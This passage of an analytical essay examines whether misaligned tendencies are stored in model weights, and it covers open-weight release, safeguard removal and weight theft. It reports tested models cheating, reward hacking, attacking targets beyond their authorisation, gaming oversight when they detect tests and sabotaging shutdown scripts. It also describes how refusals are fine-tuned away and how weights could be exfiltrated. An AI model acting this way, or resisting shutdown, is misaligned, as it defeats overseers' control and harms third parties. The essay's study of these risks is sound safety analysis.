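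This is some of the best evidence that misaligned behaviour has an internal basis, but a persona vector is not a goal in the demanding sense. It doesn't describe an outcome, and Chen and colleagues did not show a model using it to compare plans. The finding fits better with the view that training makes some characters more likely than others. Researchers have also seen such traits pass between models through training data that appears unrelated to the traits.

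### The same test with different weights

If a model's tendencies are stored in its weights, changing the weights while keeping the test the same should change what the model does. Several tests from 2026 allow this comparison.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models attack targets outside their assignment. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the real target will later install. TNW reported that OpenAI's cyberattack filters were switched off, so the filters cannot explain the difference.

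Socket, a software security vendor, reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI measured how often models went beyond the target they had permission to attack. OpenAI later compared two models specialised for security work, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, in a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack. The results are in The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian report that draws on The Verge.

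The widest comparison comes from the AI security company Gray Swan (2026), which launched a public tracker of AI hazards in December. The tracker includes rates of reward hacking, and iAfrica, a news site relying on TechCrunch's reporting, lists these rates for individual models across 25 scenarios.

| Behaviour | Tester | Higher rate | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested simulated supply-chain attack | AISI | GPT-6 Astra, 29.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.3% |
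| Going beyond the authorised target | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, 48% | GPT-6 Astra, 0% |
| Breaking limits in a test based on the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Cyber, about 5% | GPT-6 Cyber, under 1% |
| Reward hacking | Gray Swan | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% |

Differences this large are hard to explain unless the weights matter. Gray Swan also found rates between 0.7% and 9.5% for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, while xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%. Its account and iAfrica's differ slightly on the lowest score and the version of Astra, but this doesn't affect the contrast. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, said firms that run open-weight models on their own machines would want to know that a model has "reasonable alignment built in".

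In the table, Astra looks much worse than Sol in AISI's test and much better in OpenAI's. OpenAI had a commercial interest in its result, but the results may also differ because the two organisations tested different situations. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was also less likely than Sol to take destructive actions or get round controls while browsing or doing office work. If both sets of results are right, nobody can rank the two models on a single scale of misalignment, because each set of weights produces worse behaviour than the other in some situations and better behaviour in others.

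Part of AISI's result may also reflect capability. The rate at which a model completes an attack is roughly

rate of completed attacks = chance that it tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries

Astra is better at cyberattacks than Sol, so it might complete more of them even if it tried no more often. But the security models show that a more capable model doesn't necessarily overreach more. The Insider reports that GPT-6 Cyber broke its limits less often than GPT-5.6 Cyber, yet scored higher on the exploit-writing test ExploitGym, at 48.5% against 32.1%. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that the company built GPT-5.6 Cyber from Sol and trained it to refuse fewer high-risk security tasks. That training may have affected how it treated other limits, which complicates the comparison.

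Changing a model's weights sometimes makes little difference to how often it cheats. AISI also counted how often five models cheated in its tests of hacking skill, by taking shortcuts or breaking the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Three successive OpenAI models cheated at rates of 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6%. GPT-5.4's figure comes from 475 runs, and if the other two had a similar number, chance could explain the differences between them. Perhaps current training methods produce some tendency to cheat in nearly every model. This tendency has also had consequences outside simulations, as AISI disclosed that agents in one of its exercises had acted against real people and organisations.

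### The same weights under different conditions

Critics of step 2 can point to many cases in which a model's behaviour changes while its weights do not. In a variant of their experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a cue appeared in the prompt. The model gave misaligned answers to the open questions about half the time with the cue and less than 0.1% of the time without it. The same weights would therefore have seemed aligned or badly misaligned depending on whether a tester happened to include the cue.

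MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar split that nobody had designed. After they gave their misaligned model standard safety training based on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned on some tasks where it acted as an agent. The training had made the misalignment depend on the situation. This could be worse for a developer than no improvement, because conversations are the easiest behavior to check.

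The framing of the training data also matters, but it works by changing the weights. Betley and colleagues kept the assistant's insecure code the same but changed the users' requests to ask for it for a security class, and the broad misalignment disappeared. MacDiarmid and colleagues told their model during training that reward hacking was acceptable in that setting. It still hacked almost all the time, but its misalignment in other areas was 75% to 90% lower. A model seems to learn more from an example than the action itself. The same flawed code can make a malicious character more likely if the assistant gives it to a user secretly, or a helpful one if the assistant provides it for a lesson.

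Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. In revisions to its safety documentation for Astra, OpenAI (2026) uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how it is being graded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" to mean acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was supposed to measure. OpenAI measures metagaming only in the model's written reasoning, so a model that recognised a test without writing that down would not be counted.

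This makes good results harder to interpret. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, another LessWrong post, argues that whatever made Sol misaligned probably affected Astra too, because OpenAI released the two models less than two months apart and plausibly trained them in similar ways. For Astra to be much better aligned, OpenAI would have had to correct serious failures quickly with new techniques. The post concedes that this argument is partly speculative, and two months may have been enough. AISI's result gives the argument some support, but it does not show whether Astra recognised OpenAI's tests or behaves better in the situations they covered.

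### The DeepSeek shutdown test

In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes one of them. The model solved a series of maths problems on a simulated computer. Partway through, it received a warning that moving on to the next problem would start a script that would shut it down. It could accept this or alter the script and carry on.

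The model disabled the script in 39% of runs when it received only the warning, and in 2.56% when it also received an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown.

The test shows both a capability and a tendency, but it is much more informative about the tendency. The model disabled the script many times, so it was able to do so. But Fangcun had given it access to the file, and changing a short script is a minor task for a model that can program, so its success is weak evidence that it could defeat a properly protected shutdown mechanism. The weights, the script and the model's access were presumably the same in both conditions, so the instruction must have caused the fall from 39% to 2.56% by changing what the model was disposed to do rather than its ability.

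It is unclear what kind of tendency this is. When the model received only a warning, it had been asked to solve problems but not to let the script run, so it may have treated the shutdown as another obstacle. According to Rzeczpospolita, the researchers cautioned that the result does not mean the model consciously tried to avoid being switched off. The runs in which it ignored an explicit instruction are rarer but more troubling, because the user's wishes were clear. According to *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the model also stopped another agent's program to free up memory after being told not to interfere with it. Fangcun's researchers wrote that the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution".

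Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, had run a very similar test in May 2025, with an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* reports that in 100 runs per model, OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged the shutdown script 12 times, o3 seven times and o4-mini once. The models from Google, Anthropic and xAI always complied, so the weights made a difference in this test as well.

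Palisade later varied the wording. NDTV Profit's *Why Are Top AI Models Resisting Shutdown Command?* (2025) reports that models resisted far more often when the researchers told them they would never run again, which might suggest something like a drive to survive. But some models still resisted when the instructions were clear and specified that only their computer environment would shut down. Palisade thought reinforcement learning had most likely taught some models to put completing tasks ahead of following instructions, though it said this needed more research. If so, the models were resisting shutdown to finish the task, which is roughly what writers on advanced agents had predicted for almost any goal.

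A model can resist shutdown without having much of the ability that would make this resistance dangerous. Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* describes a study of the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro that DeepSeek paid the consultancy Concordia AI to carry out. Concordia judged that the model had limited ability to copy itself or deceive its creators, yet it sometimes resisted being shut down. An August version of the model was substantially safer than the April version, and Fangcun also found the model it tested safer than earlier DeepSeek models in several tests. So developers can reduce such tendencies through training, at least as measured by tests. Fangcun warned that the model it tested often seemed to recognise that it was in a test, so it might behave differently in ordinary use.

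### Fixed goals and conditional tendencies

The evidence fits conditional tendencies better than fixed goals. For a given situation, a model's weights determine how likely each possible action is:

probability of an action = *f*(weights, situation)

Copying the weights file copies everything that determines how the model responds to a situation, including situations nobody has tried. A fixed goal would be a special case, in which the model's actions varied with the situation but always served the same goal. Marks and colleagues deliberately produced something fairly close to this. The tests of commercial models show models that often cheat, overreach or work around obstacles in some conditions and rarely do in others. None of these tests shows a single goal persisting across unrelated tasks and over long periods.

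These tendencies are still broader than a list of habits. Training on insecure code changed answers about ruling the world, and training on reward hacking led to sabotage. The weights seem to hold something between separate habits and a single overarching goal. Such a goal might become more likely if developers reward models for pursuing distant ends over longer tasks, but current experiments do not test this prediction.

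The sociotechnical critics are therefore right that a rate such as 39% depends on the situation as well as the model. But the disposition to behave one way after a bare warning and another way after a clear instruction is a property of the weights. Step 2 is defensible as the claim that weights can store tendencies which, in some situations, lead a model to pursue ends that its developers and users would reject. The stronger claim that today's models have a settled plan of their own is not well supported.

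When a model's tendencies depend on the situation, it also matters who controls the situation. A developer that hosts a model can add an instruction to every task telling the model to allow shutdown. Anyone who ran a copy of the DeepSeek model without that instruction could expect a rate closer to the 39% than to the 2.56%.

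## Open release and what stays behind

Anyone who downloads a model's published weights controls the conditions in which it runs. This is the simplest form of step 3 of the argument, because nobody has to steal the weights and the model doesn't have to act on its own.

### From the developer's servers to a downloaded file

Before release, the model runs only on computers that the developer owns or rents. Each request passes through the developer's software, which may add instructions, screen the request for dangerous content, and keep a record of it. A second filter may check the answer. Staff can look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, close an account, or tighten a filter for every user at once.

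CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people had used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this partly because Claude runs on a closed system that it oversees. If the same people had used a downloaded model on their own machines, its developer would probably never have known, and would have had no account to ban.

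To release a model openly, the developer uploads the weights to a public site such as Hugging Face, usually with a licence and a description of the model. Other people download the weights and run the model on their own hardware. They get the model's abilities, tendencies and trained refusals, but not the developer's filters, monitoring or added instructions. The developer could publish a filter as well, but the person running the model would decide whether to switch it on.

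Later corrections don't reach existing copies either. CBS News reports that Mindgard, an AI security company, took a week to get past the trained limits of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The model then gave out information on bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard told Moonshot but had received no reply by the time of the report. Closed models have such weaknesses too, but their developers can repair the version everyone uses. Moonshot could only have published a better version, and anyone who preferred the faulty one could have kept it.

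Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a July 2026 statement for the company that developers cannot withdraw weights once they have released them. Some practical limits do affect how far a release spreads, since a hosting site can delete its copy and the largest models need expensive hardware. Many people also use open-weight models through companies that run them as a service. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight models built in China. The companies hosting such models could filter and monitor requests much as a developer does. But someone with bad intentions can avoid those companies, and deleting one copy does not remove the others.

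The developer also has to make this permanent decision using the evidence available at the time of release. A better scaffold may later bring out abilities that no tester saw, much as changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of puzzle games. Defences may also improve, so old weights can become less dangerous.

### Why refusals are easier to remove than abilities

The argument depends on differences in how much training each step takes. A model's abilities come largely from its long pre-training. Developers add refusals near the end with much less training, and other people can remove them with less still, leaving most of the abilities intact. This fits Harding and Sharadin's view that refusal training mainly affects whether a model attempts a task.

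Such removal is common. One form of it is called "abliteration", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". Peter Garraghan, founder of Mindgard, which sells protection against such problems, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. A search for the word on Hugging Face returned more than 8,000 models, though that count probably includes many variants of the same few models, and it doesn't measure how well the altered models work or what people do with them. Once one person has altered a model and shared it, others can download the file instead of repeating the work.

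Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless". That seems right for a user who wants to cause harm, but too strong for everyone else. A company that uses an open-weight model to process invoices has no reason to remove its refusals, and would want a model that doesn't cheat or disable its controls. Alignment in an open-weight model therefore protects more against the model's own unwanted behaviour than against misuse by its user.

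Even that protection may not last, since users often fine-tune open-weight models. In the insecure-code experiment described earlier, Betley and colleagues found that narrow training could produce misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. A company could accidentally damage a well-aligned model this way, and the original developer would have no way of noticing.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

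Because other people can remove a model's refusals, a developer needs to know before release what the model could do after somebody had tried hard to make it dangerous. OpenAI tried to find this out for its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, using an approach that its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls malicious fine-tuning. The researchers tried to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a programming agent on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player finds and exploits weaknesses in a practice system.

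They then compared the altered gpt-oss with closed and open-weight models. It did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below its "High" capability level for both biology and cybersecurity. (OpenAI uses these levels to decide which safeguards a model needs.) The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biology capabilities already available in open-weight models, but that it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

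This is a much better test of a release than asking the finished model dangerous questions and counting its refusals. OpenAI also had more skill and computing power than most people who would want to misuse the model, so few of them were likely to do much better at the time. But the company was judging its own product and looked at only two areas of misuse. The study was not designed to test whether gpt-oss had harmful tendencies of its own.

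The reassurance also comes largely from gpt-oss's limited capabilities. It was less capable than a model that was itself below the threshold for concern. The same procedure could lead to the opposite conclusion for a much stronger model, and the developer would then have to keep the weights private or find a way to make them less dangerous.

### Making the file itself safer

One way to reduce the risk of open release is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that the model has no dangerous ability for anyone to uncover. Teaching a model a subject it never learned should take more work than removing a refusal.

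O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered out text about dual-use biology, which could serve both medicine and weapons, and then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models did much worse on a proxy test of knowledge about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge, the models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier defences added after training had withstood.

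The main limit is that a filtered model could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt. A person with the right documents, or a search tool that can find them, could supply much of what the filter had removed. The models were also small by current standards, and a larger one might work out some of the missing facts from the biology and chemistry that remained.

Filtering probably works better against some dangers than others. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) expresses interest in using it against dangerous abilities "that depend on specialized knowledge", but calls it an active research question rather than an established solution. Knowledge of how to handle a particular pathogen fits that description. Writing exploits fits it less well, because much of the skill is ordinary programming, and few developers would want to release a model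 that couldn't program. There is also no obvious set of documents to remove to prevent a model from cheating or resisting shutdown, because reinforcement learning may produce those tendencies even if no training text describes them.

A second approach, tamper-resistant training, tries to make the safeguards harder to undo without changing the training data. During training, the developer simulates attempts to remove a safeguard and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that their safeguards could survive thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues re-examined this and another defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat them. A developer can train only against attacks it has thought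 of, and people who download the file can keep trying new ones for years.

Researchers have also tried to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of the network, which the developer can delete before release. This might let a developer train one model, keep the complete version for approved users and publish the reduced one. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested a version of this in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) on a small model trained on Wikipedia. They directed what it learned about biology into chosen weights, then removed those weights. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after an earlier unlearning method.

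In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei cites more recent work on "modular training strategies" by Anthropic and AE Studio, another AI research company, as an example of methods that may make open-weight models safer. He gives no results. Deleting part of a network has some of the same limits as filtering. The developer must decide in advance which knowledge is dangerous, and a user can still supply the missing information from elsewhere.

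All three approaches protect at the level of the model, but only some of them involve alignment. A model without knowledge of pathogens is no better aligned than one with it. Still, against misuse by people who hold the weights, missing knowledge may protect better than good tendencies because it is harder to reverse.

### How far open models lag

The danger of an open release also depends on how capable open-weight models are. Analysts often describe this as a lag, the time between a closed model first reaching some level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. In October 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months, using an index combining many benchmarks.

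More recent estimates vary, partly because they measure different things. Anthropic says in its statement that distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, can bring the best Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that leading Chinese AI founders put the country about two years behind the United States because of a shortage of computing power. Both estimates compare countries, so they are only a rough guide to open-weight models, even though many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. According to CBS News, Moonshot says that its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

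An average can therefore hide that a model is nearly level in programming but well behind in biology. The lag in dangerous abilities is the one that matters here. Thinking Machines Lab cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. An open-weight model of similar skill would have been due by July 2026 if the lag were three months, while a two-year lag would give software companies until April 2028 to repair the flaws such a model could find.

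The lag gives society some time to prepare, but it also weakens the case for relying on the safeguards around closed models. If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by a roughly constant interval, whatever a closed model can do today will later be available without filters or monitoring. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep similar abilities from malicious people elsewhere.

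### The dispute of July 2026

These questions became a public argument in July 2026, after reports that American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft organised a letter in their defence, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon, while CBS News says "more than 70". OpenAI signed after publication, so the two counts may have been made at different times.

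The companies argued in the letter that closed models are not inherently safe, since attackers can breach them and outsiders may be unable to detect their failures. They said that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure and leave important technology with a handful of companies. In their view, open weights let a large community study how models behave, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. They accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but thought prohibition was the wrong response.

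One case already seemed to support the advocates of open release. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that summer, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models. According to Hall, safety restrictions kept those models from analysing some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model. The restrictions had hindered the victim of an attack, which makes it harder to claim that more safeguards always mean more safety. A closed developer could reduce this problem by giving approved defenders fuller access, though a company in an emergency may not have time to apply.

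Amodei replied three days after the letter. In his statement for Anthropic, he says the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He accepts that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He also thinks the proposed ban would not reach the people likely to misuse a model, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

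He disagrees with the letter on two points. He doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely in both cases. He considers open-weight models potentially riskier mainly because it is very hard to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use. He wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

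Both sides had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Amodei acknowledged that some people had accused the company of protecting its business. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open-weight models. Neither text gives evidence that would settle whether open models pose more risk, which Amodei says tests should decide.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the letter's claims are mostly about the benefits of openness and are compatible with everything in step 3. Publishing a model's weights can make it easier for researchers to study and harder for its developer to control. The letter does challenge step 5, however. If outsiders working on open models produced better defences than a few companies could alone, open release might make society safer even though each released model had lost its safeguards.

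### Releasing in stages

Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, took a position between the two a few days later. It had recently published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It argues that whether a release is safe depends on both the model and the "ecosystem" it enters, including how quickly organisations repair their software and whether they can detect attacks. On this view, the same weights could be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable next year.

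The company recognises that defenders need access to capable models to prepare, but that widening access also adds people who could misuse them. It proposes to widen access in stages. A developer might first offer a model through a monitored service, then let customers fine-tune it on the developer's own servers, or give fuller access to defenders it has vetted. At each stage, it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. Only the last stage, publishing the weights, cannot be reversed, so it makes sense to learn as much as possible beforehand. The developer would also have to move through the stages quickly, because lessons from one model may be out of date by the time the next appears.

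Thinking Machines Lab asked whether publishing Inkling's weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It ran its own tests, commissioned four outside organisations to run others and carried out a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case capabilities. One of the four, Apollo Research, looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. This testing was broader than the testing OpenAI had reported for gpt-oss, since it examined tendencies as well as capabilities. The company concluded that a release was unlikely to add material risk.

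It warns that such a finding is "important but not sufficient", because a model may also make an existing ability easier to use. Comparing each model to those already available can also mislead. If every developer releases something slightly more capable than the last open-weight model, each release can look harmless while the total change is large.

Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including an agent's permissions and the isolated environment in which it runs. Each person who downloads an open-weight model builds their own system around it, and the developer can recommend permissions and isolation but cannot require them. If Ghosh is right, an open release leaves the most important safety decisions to the people who download the model.

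### DeepSeek's three tiers

The clearest acceptance of step 3 by an open-weight developer came in December 2026, when DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on severe risks. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports DeepSeek's reasoning that it has less control over how people use weights once it publishes them, and that the guardrails on its own service do not come with them. It therefore assesses the release of weights separately from access through its website or its API, which lets other software use the model. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) adds that approval for the hosted service does not automatically authorise publication of the weights.

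The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight models and with the most advanced models of any kind. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that a model receives a separate tier for each area, so an otherwise ordinary model that is skilled at hacking could still face strict conditions. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes the tiers as follows.

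| Tier | The model's level in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | Passing the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight models, but below the frontier | Further analysis against the company's "red lines", measures to reduce risk, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Approval by the committee and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

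DeepSeek will test models intended for open release without the protections of its hosted service because, according to TechNode, users could run them that way. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) lists this testing among the conditions for L2, whereas the other accounts apply it to every candidate for open release. Removing the service's filters is a weaker test than OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning because it leaves the model's trained refusals in place, and other people can remove those. Unless DeepSeek also tests versions with the refusals removed, it may underestimate what a determined user could get from the weights.

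According to 程, the assessment asks what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in a given channel can make the risk acceptable. At L2, the company prioritises protections that continue to work after release. It also filters training data and attaches licence terms that forbid harmful uses, which may influence a legitimate business but will do little to stop a criminal.

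刘 reports that DeepSeek also holds that severe risk depends not only on a model's capabilities but on its tendencies, the resources it can use and the setting in which it runs. The company accepts much of the sociotechnical view but still concludes that some weights should stay private.

The tiers are relative. Suppose DeepSeek has a model at the frontier of cyberattack skill and decides not to publish it. If another company later publishes the weights of a stronger model, DeepSeek's model would fall to L1 and need only the ordinary assessment. This is reasonable if releasing DeepSeek's model would then add little to what attackers already have. But it also lets the least cautious developer weaken the requirements for the rest. According to 程, DeepSeek's assessments record cumulative as well as marginal contributions to risk, which might help if the company gives the cumulative ones enough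 weight.

Much depends on DeepSeek's own judgement. Delo.ua's *DeepSeek обмежить доступ до своїх найпотужніших моделей ШІ через ризик кібератак*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the red lines rely on expert assessments in fields where experts do not all agree. DeepSeek describes the rules as precautionary commitments until regulation is settled. Its ethics committee has at least seven people from the company's own teams and may invite outside experts when necessary. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises once safety conflicts with commercial interests.

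That regulation may come from Beijing. Cheung and Wang wrote in August 2026 that the Chinese government was moving towards a similar arrangement, in which developers could release basic capabilities freely, frontier capabilities would face a security review and the most sensitive models would remain within China. If both the government and the company apply these rules strictly, the lag between open and closed models will be partly a choice, because the strongest Chinese models may exist for months before anyone can download them. Until then, their weights would be stored on a company's servers and would be worth stealing. 程 reports that DeepSeek's policy also calls for protecting the weights against theft.

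## Theft of weights and copying through outputs

A developer that keeps its weights private has to protect them from theft. Someone who steals them can do much the same things as someone who downloads an open-weight model, including training away the model's refusals. The main difference is that the public, and perhaps the developer, may never learn that the copy exists.

### What a thief gains

Developers pay to train a model once, and the result is a file that costs almost nothing to copy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. A person who steals the weights has the finished product and needs only computers to run it, whereas someone who stole the plans for a jet engine would still have to build the engine.

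Consider a model with 1.05 trillion weights, which developers usually call parameters. If the file uses one byte for each:

1.05 × 10^12 weights × 1 byte = 1.05 terabytes

A portable drive can hold that much. Over a connection that carries 100 megabytes a second, the transfer takes:

1.05 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 10^8 bytes per second = 10,500 seconds, or about 2.9 hours

Many people run models at half a byte per weight, which loses some quality but would halve both figures. The file's size also helps the developer. If the machines holding the weights could send out only one megabyte a second, the transfer would take about 12 days, giving staff more time to notice it. A limit like this would not stop an employee from walking out with a drive.

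The thief then needs chips with enough fast memory to hold the whole model. Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip in 2025, has 141 gigabytes. Eight of them have 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves only 78 gigabytes for the other data the model needs while running. Newer chips have more memory, so one server with eight of them would be enough. If each chip rents for $4 an hour, the server costs $32 an hour, which a small criminal group could afford.

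Running the model at a larger scale is much more expensive. Suppose the server writes 2,000 tokens a second, enough for 40 agents working at 50 tokens a second each. A thief who wanted 10,000 agents would need 250 servers, or 2,000 chips, at a cost of about $70 million a year. These speeds and prices are only illustrative, but they fit Ord's point that stealing weights saves the cost of training but not the cost of running the model. Stealing weights to run them at this scale mostly makes sense for governments and big companies.

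### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used scale for weight security comes from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues asked what it would take to protect weights from increasingly skilled attackers. The report defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that each should stop. It also estimates how feasible each route of attack would be for different kinds of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to states. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, puts the number of distinct routes at 38 in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

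| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough upper limit on their resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten specialists, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
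| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations when the weights are a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to write detailed requirements for the highest security level, describes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known. It claims only that SL5 security "could plausibly thwart" them. It also calls for rules that let AI developers stay productive, which may be hard to reconcile with strict security. Researchers need the weights for experiments, and the company needs them on many machines to serve customers, so the developer can't simply lock them away.

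Developers rarely say publicly which security level they have reached. Google DeepMind was a partial exception in 2025, when it said it had put SL2 protections in place. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. If that guess is about right, many developers could not count on stopping a well-organised criminal group, let alone a state that made the weights a priority.

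### When a developer concedes that a model is dangerous

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do serious harm, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. By late summer 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had each said that their most powerful models might substantially help someone make biological weapons, or that they could not rule this out. They could no longer argue that these models lacked the ability, so they had to show that nobody could use it.

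That argument depends on two kinds of protection against misuse. Filters, account checks and monitoring must stop people from getting dangerous help through the developer's service, and security must stop them from stealing the weights and running the model elsewhere. Suppose a developer's filters were perfect, but each year there was a 10% chance that criminals would steal and publish the weights. Over three years, the chance of a leak would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

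Outsiders can check a developer's filters more easily than its security. Testers can try to get past a filter and publish how often they succeed, whereas a developer that described its security in detail would be helping attackers. Even general claims about security can be narrower than they seem. Anthropic said in 2025 that its security protected against organised criminals and corporate spies, but its standard left out insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. This is a large exception because an outsider who takes over such an insider's account gets the same access.

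The security a model needs depends on what a thief could do with it. SL3 might be adequate if the main fear is that criminals will publish weights that help amateurs make a weapon, since the most capable states have their own weapons programmes. It would not be adequate for a model that greatly speeds up AI research, because a rival state would have strong reason to steal it. Such a theft would also put pressure on the developer to move faster, because it would no longer have a lead that gave it time to work on safety.

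The security that protects weights from thieves also has to work against the model itself, since a model trying to copy its own weights would face many of the same barriers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by the company's own models.

### Known thefts and leaks

Few thefts of weights are publicly known. In October 2022 NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and images, disclosed a break-in, and copies of its image model soon spread on file-sharing networks. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of Mistral's models.

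Someone with legitimate access leaked Mistral's weights, and the same probably happened with LLaMA's. None of the three models had catastrophic capabilities. Meta asked websites to take down copies of LLaMA, but people kept sharing them. The leak may even have done some good, since it let many more people study and improve language models, and Meta released the next version openly.

Other cases involved secrets about AI but not weights. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI had told its staff about the breach but not the public. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about Google's AI chips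 and data centres.

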